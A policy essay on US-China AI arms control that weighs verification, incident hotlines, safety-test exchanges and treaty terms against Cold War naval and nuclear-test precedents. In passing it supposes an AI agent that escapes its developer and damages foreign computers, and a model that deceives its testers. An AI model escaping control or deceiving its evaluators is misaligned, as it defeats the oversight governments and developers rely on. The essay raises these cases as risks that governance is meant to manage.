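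The parties could also agree on every measurement and still disagree about what it means. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on training compute or a score on a safety test may not capture the danger that governments want to prevent. Suppose Chinese engineers found a way to train a much more capable model without exceeding the compute threshold. Washington might accuse China of breaking the spirit of the agreement, Beijing could truthfully reply that it had kept every rule, and no measurement could settle the dispute.

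Verification replaces a broad question about a rival's intentions with narrower questions about people, devices and rules. A grievance can make a government distrust the answers, but engineers from both countries can settle some of these questions by taking devices apart and testing them together. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used, so rivals would have to start examining equipment together well before they had an agreement that relied on it.

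## Confidence-building measures and treaty terms for parties with a grievance

Engineers will need years to make most of these inspection methods reliable, and two governments that distrust each other may want to agree on something sooner. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from AI and the technology changes faster than they negotiate. It recommends considering confidence-building measures, which the Cold War powers used to reduce danger without limiting their weapons. As Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, such measures need little trust, and a state can drop one to protest a rival's conduct. But states with hostile aims can join them almost as easily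 as other states.

### What each measure would cost a state acting in bad faith

In Kydd's game, if keeping up a hotline mattered 2 percent as much as the main agreement, a hostile state that saw more than a 1 percent chance that its rival was benign would gain by faking cooperation. Most of the measures proposed for AI have similarly low stakes.

| Measure | Cost to a state acting in bad faith | What taking part can reveal |
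|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost none, until it has to report its own accident | Little, unless a state reports something its rival would have missed |
| Notice of dangerous events | Small if the rival could see the event anyway | Little, for the same reason |
| Exchange of safety test methods | Some technical knowledge, though it can hold back the best | How well the other side understands a risk |
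| AI safety in parallel | The cost of regulating its own companies | Whether it takes the risk seriously at home |

An incident channel, like the one Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, is meant for cases such as an AI agent that escapes its developer and damages computers in the other country. A quick call could stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack, but a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. Shoker and colleagues point out that a claim of malfunction is more credible if the state had already disclosed the weakness that caused it. Disclosure is a better signal than the call because it is risky, since the rival might exploit the weakness before engineers fix it.

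Governments could also give notice of planned events, such as large training runs. During its invasion of Ukraine, Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches under a Cold War arrangement. This lowered the risk that Washington would misread a launch, but it revealed almost nothing about Russia's wider aims. A notice reveals more when it covers something the rival couldn't have seen, such as a model that deceived its testers, and a hostile state would leave out that kind of notice.

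In an exchange of safety test methods, each side would explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities before release. Brookings wants the two sides to share these methods regularly and without payment. They would have some common ground to start from. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of their main American sources, so the overlap may have shrunk.

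A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore describes incident reporting and risk-management procedures as safer to discuss than technical work. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more willing to accept the risk. He thinks that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

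A state acting in bad faith could attend these talks, take notes and offer only what it had already published. Expertise would be harder to fake, and Sheehan thinks conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is evidence of competence but not of goodwill, since a hostile state may test its own models very carefully.

It isn't obvious who would attend. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the officials who know how to test models mostly lack authority, and those with authority lack the expertise. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't block a model's release. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations, which would make it an awkward partner for exchanging results.

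Sheehan calls his wider approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and use talks to learn what the other is doing. China already makes companies register and test models. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to offer their most capable models for up to 30 days of government testing before release.

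The parallel approach, in which each state adopts safeguards on its own, suits countries with a grievance. Nobody signs a concession or admits a foreign inspector, so opponents have little to attack. It could also calm the fear that the rival is racing ahead with no safeguards. But a state that does only what it would have done anyway doesn't show that it would give anything up for the sake of cooperation. Other countries also couldn't see some of its measures, since the American government intends to keep its benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities secret.

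### Rules for warships, 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other at sea. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing the whole crew. Washington had proposed talks that March, but Moscow accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, banned mock attacks, and called for advance notice of dangerous activities. It did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. Delegations from the two navies were to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

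The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement seems to have worked. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports second-hand that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships sailed to the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war, and no serious incident followed.

The yearly review continued even when relations were much worse. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around a single American ship in the Barents Sea, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, planned for May. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer argued that postponement would let Moscow claim Washington had broken the agreement, and that the review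 was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish hospitality.

In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then obstructed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

An American delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement partly because it set the navy apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces as the service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. Equal treatment can matter a lot to a country that remembers being treated as inferior, and it is easy to offer. Pedrozo, who helped negotiate a maritime consultation agreement with China in the 1990s, argues against signing a Chinese version partly because it would force the US Navy to treat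 China's navy as an equal. His comparison of the two fleets is out of date, since China's navy now has more ships than the US Navy.

Pedrozo's other objections are stronger. Between 2005 and 2009, Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the interference with American ships and aircraft, and a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover them. The two countries also disagree about whether foreign forces may conduct surveillance within 200 nautical miles of the coast. A National Defense University study concluded that China harassed American surveillance ships and aircraft on purpose, to make their missions riskier. Rules meant to prevent accidents do little when one side wants the other to feel at risk. The two governments adopted voluntary rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, but dangerous encounters continued.

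An AI channel would have the same limit. It could help with a runaway agent that neither government wanted, but not with a cyberattack that one of them had ordered.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests, 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula based mostly on explosions in Nevada. But hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so the formula overestimates yields where the rock is cooler. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska.

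In 1977, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that US estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests needed correcting. To avoid underestimating the tests, it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), this led the United States to repeatedly accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty required both sides to exchange data that would have improved the formula for estimating test size, but only after ratification. The United States didn't seek ratification, so the exchange did not happen until 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty's limit on test size took effect.

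President Reagan preferred to measure nuclear tests with CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its tests, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. The White House concluded that the method was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

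The Nevada result was embarrassing because CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. Soviet seismic instruments, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, put it at the planned 140 kilotons, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. Both readings could have come from an honest test. If CORRTEX was within about 30 percent of the true yield 95 percent of the time, as the administration claimed, it would read a 140-kiloton test as above 150 about 30 percent of the time.

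Officials who had spent years treating such readings as evidence of Soviet cheating now had to explain one from their own test. In February 1990, the first report on Soviet compliance under Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, dropped the charge of "likely" violations, and that September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty with new verification rules. Better relations under Gorbachev probably mattered more than the experiment, but the experiment gave both sides direct experience of a false alarm.

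In an AI equivalent, each country would run a training job of known size while the other measured the job with the equipment it planned to use under a treaty. A hostile state would find this harder to accept than a hotline, because it would have to open a data centre to foreign engineers. It might also benefit by learning where the equipment was weak.

### Equal and unequal obligations

After losing the First Opium War, China ceded Hong Kong to Britain in 1842, opened five ports and paid an indemnity. Later treaties fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The United States obtained that exemption in 1844 without fighting a war and kept it until 1943. The Chinese call these the "unequal treaties", and opponents can use the phrase to object to any agreement that requires more of China than of others.

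According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Mao Zedong dismissed Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, as imperialist propaganda. For years China also denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it joined in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. So a country's objection to unequal terms can fade if the terms favour it.

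The Non-Proliferation Treaty also denied India the status of a nuclear-weapon state, which it reserves for countries that tested a weapon before 1967. China had tested one in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and India didn't test until 1974. India would have had to give up weapons that its recent enemy could keep. That was reason enough to refuse, even without memories of colonial rule, but India drew on such memories in explaining its refusal. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Ten years later India agreed to international inspections of 14 of its 22 power reactors, after a deal with the United States that let it choose which ones to open. India seems to have objected less to being inspected than to being given inferior status.

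*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar treaty for AI, together with an advanced AI project run by the United States and its allies. It predicts that adversaries will criticise the project as they criticise export controls, and suggests opening it to inspection to reassure them. Inspection might reduce Chinese fears about what the project was doing, but China would still be outside it.

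Even a cap that applied to everyone could create a privileged group. If governments banned training runs above a certain size but allowed existing models to stay in use, countries that had already trained larger models would keep them and other countries could never catch up. Chinese critics could fairly compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. The parties could let the country that is behind train one model as large as the leader's biggest, but the leader would then give up its advantage and both would accept another risky training run.

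### Inspectors, secrecy and disputed findings

Inspectors usually have legal immunity while they work, so that the host can't arrest them for what they find. Foreigners with immunity in China would remind a Chinese nationalist of the time when foreigners were exempt from Chinese courts. China already accepts such immunity for chemical weapons inspectors, who come from an international body and visit other members on the same terms. An AI agreement could copy that arrangement, or use inspectors from both countries, as ABACC does in Argentina and Brazil.

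A host can also have a right to refuse individual inspectors, which makes spying harder but can help the host obstruct inspections. In 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. A limit on annual refusals would reduce obstruction while preserving most of the protection against spying.

Governments should publish the full text of an agreement, since the secret parts of the 2015 agreement on "comfort women" gave its South Korean critics an argument against it. The parties could keep a new alarm about a possible violation private for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, because a public accusation makes it humiliating to admit a mistake or accept a check. But permanent secrecy hides errors. Van der Vink and Paine report that the United States refused to release Soviet test yields even though Moscow had agreed to their release. Outside scientists could test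 the seismic method of estimating yields only after a Soviet journal published yields in 1989.

The history of the nuclear test limit suggests three rules for handling disputed findings in an AI agreement. First, the two sides should calibrate their instruments together before the limit takes effect, which would have prevented years of accusations over nuclear tests. Second, they should publish how large an error they expect and allow for small breaches. The 1974 agreement allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly. Third, they should never cancel the next meeting because of a dispute.

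### Renewal, exit and conceding nothing

The Incidents at Sea Agreement renews automatically every three years unless a party gives six months' notice. Automatic renewal helps when a grievance makes the agreement unpopular, because a leader can keep it without defending it in public. With a fixed expiry date, as in New START, someone has to argue for cooperating with the old enemy at a set time, which may be just after a crisis. But an AI agreement can't simply renew unchanged, because compute thresholds go out of date quickly. The parties could let technical experts revise the threshold each year while the agreement stayed in force.

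A notice period before withdrawal gives tempers time to cool, if states respect it. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. A withdrawal clause should therefore restart the notice period after any suspension. An AI agreement would also need inspections to continue throughout the notice period, since three months can be long enough for a large training run.

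Some treaties state that signing them concedes nothing about an older dispute. Britain, Argentina and Chile claim overlapping parts of Antarctica, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 says that nothing in it gives up or strengthens any claim. It also lets members inspect each other's stations. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In 1989 they agreed that nothing said in their talks would change either side's position on who owned the islands. The next year they restored diplomatic relations, set up a direct line and agreed to give each other advance notice of military movements.

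An American-Chinese agreement could include a clause stating that it changes neither side's position on Taiwan or export controls and that neither side admits past wrongdoing. This would make it harder for opponents to claim that their government had signed away a principle, though it wouldn't make anyone feel less wronged.

### Whether to settle the history first

The best argument for addressing a grievance first is that reassurance can't remove all of its effects. Inspections and hotlines change only what each side expects the other to do, so they won't help if people would rather see an old enemy lose than share a benefit with it. A government that signs anyway gives its opponents an issue to campaign on. In South Korea, a court ruling about wartime labour led to a dispute that put an agreement to share missile intelligence with Japan at risk.

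Others would keep old quarrels out of the AI talks, because they are often harder to settle than the new problem. Two governments can agree on how to count chips without agreeing on who was to blame for a war. Making reconciliation a condition also lets whichever side is least willing to reconcile block an agreement. Brookings and Sheehan similarly want export controls, a current dispute, kept out of the talks, and Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips.

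Hecker's history of American-Chinese science describes cooperation without a political settlement. About five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction between 1972 and 1977, when the two governments had no formal relations and Taiwan's future was undecided. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a talk at a Chinese university in 1980, and on a later trip he walked through tunnels at China's nuclear test site and took home rock samples. Fear of the Soviet Union had brought the two countries together, and a shared fear of AI would have to be about as strong to do the same. Present rivalry can also undo such cooperation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met again in July 2026 at a centre their governments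 had opened together ten years earlier.

The 1965 treaty between Japan and South Korea described the treaties by which Japan had annexed Korea as "already null and void", without specifying since when. This let Japan maintain that they had once been valid, and South Korea that they never were. A companion agreement declared all claims settled "completely and finally", but in 2018 South Korea's supreme court ruled that this didn't cover damages for forced labour under illegal colonial rule. People who want history settled before an agreement can point out that the evasion eventually failed, while those who would leave history aside can reply that it allowed 53 years of trade and diplomatic relations.

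The mistake in 1965 was probably to promise finality, which went much further than leaving the past aside. An AI agreement should make no such promise. The United States and China have good reason to keep old history out of an agreement, because Washington is not in a position to settle most of the grievances from the century of humiliation. Chip controls are different because they are still in force. Negotiators can discuss them in separate talks, but each new restriction will affect how Beijing judges American offers on safety.

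### Small measures as a substitute for limits

Critics of modest steps fear that governments will use them to avoid real limits. The dispute over nuclear tests is good evidence that this happens. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the pause permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined and later pressed for CORRTEX, a method of measuring a test's yield. It works only beside a hole dug for a known test, so it can't detect secret ones. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a test ban regarded these limitations "as virtues", because arguing about the method used up time. Gaffney himself opposed a ban, so his account is hard to dismiss as campaigning for one.

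Small steps don't always have this effect. The two navies' agreement and SALT I came out of the same summit in May 1972, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, four years after the joint experiment. But a delay of several years would matter far more for AI. Even if training methods improved only at Barnett's low estimate of the rate, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 15 after eight years, and inspectors would have almost no chance of finding it.

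*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) plans for limits on AI training from the start. It proposes that the United States and China first set up secure channels, exchange information and pay for prototype verification equipment, then negotiate a ban on training above a strict threshold. The prototypes are the most important part of that first step because a ban would need them, whereas a hotline can run for decades without making a ban easier to verify. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus rather than the immediate goal, and accepts that parallel action may prove insufficient, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. They could adapt much faster if their engineers had already measured each other's data centres.
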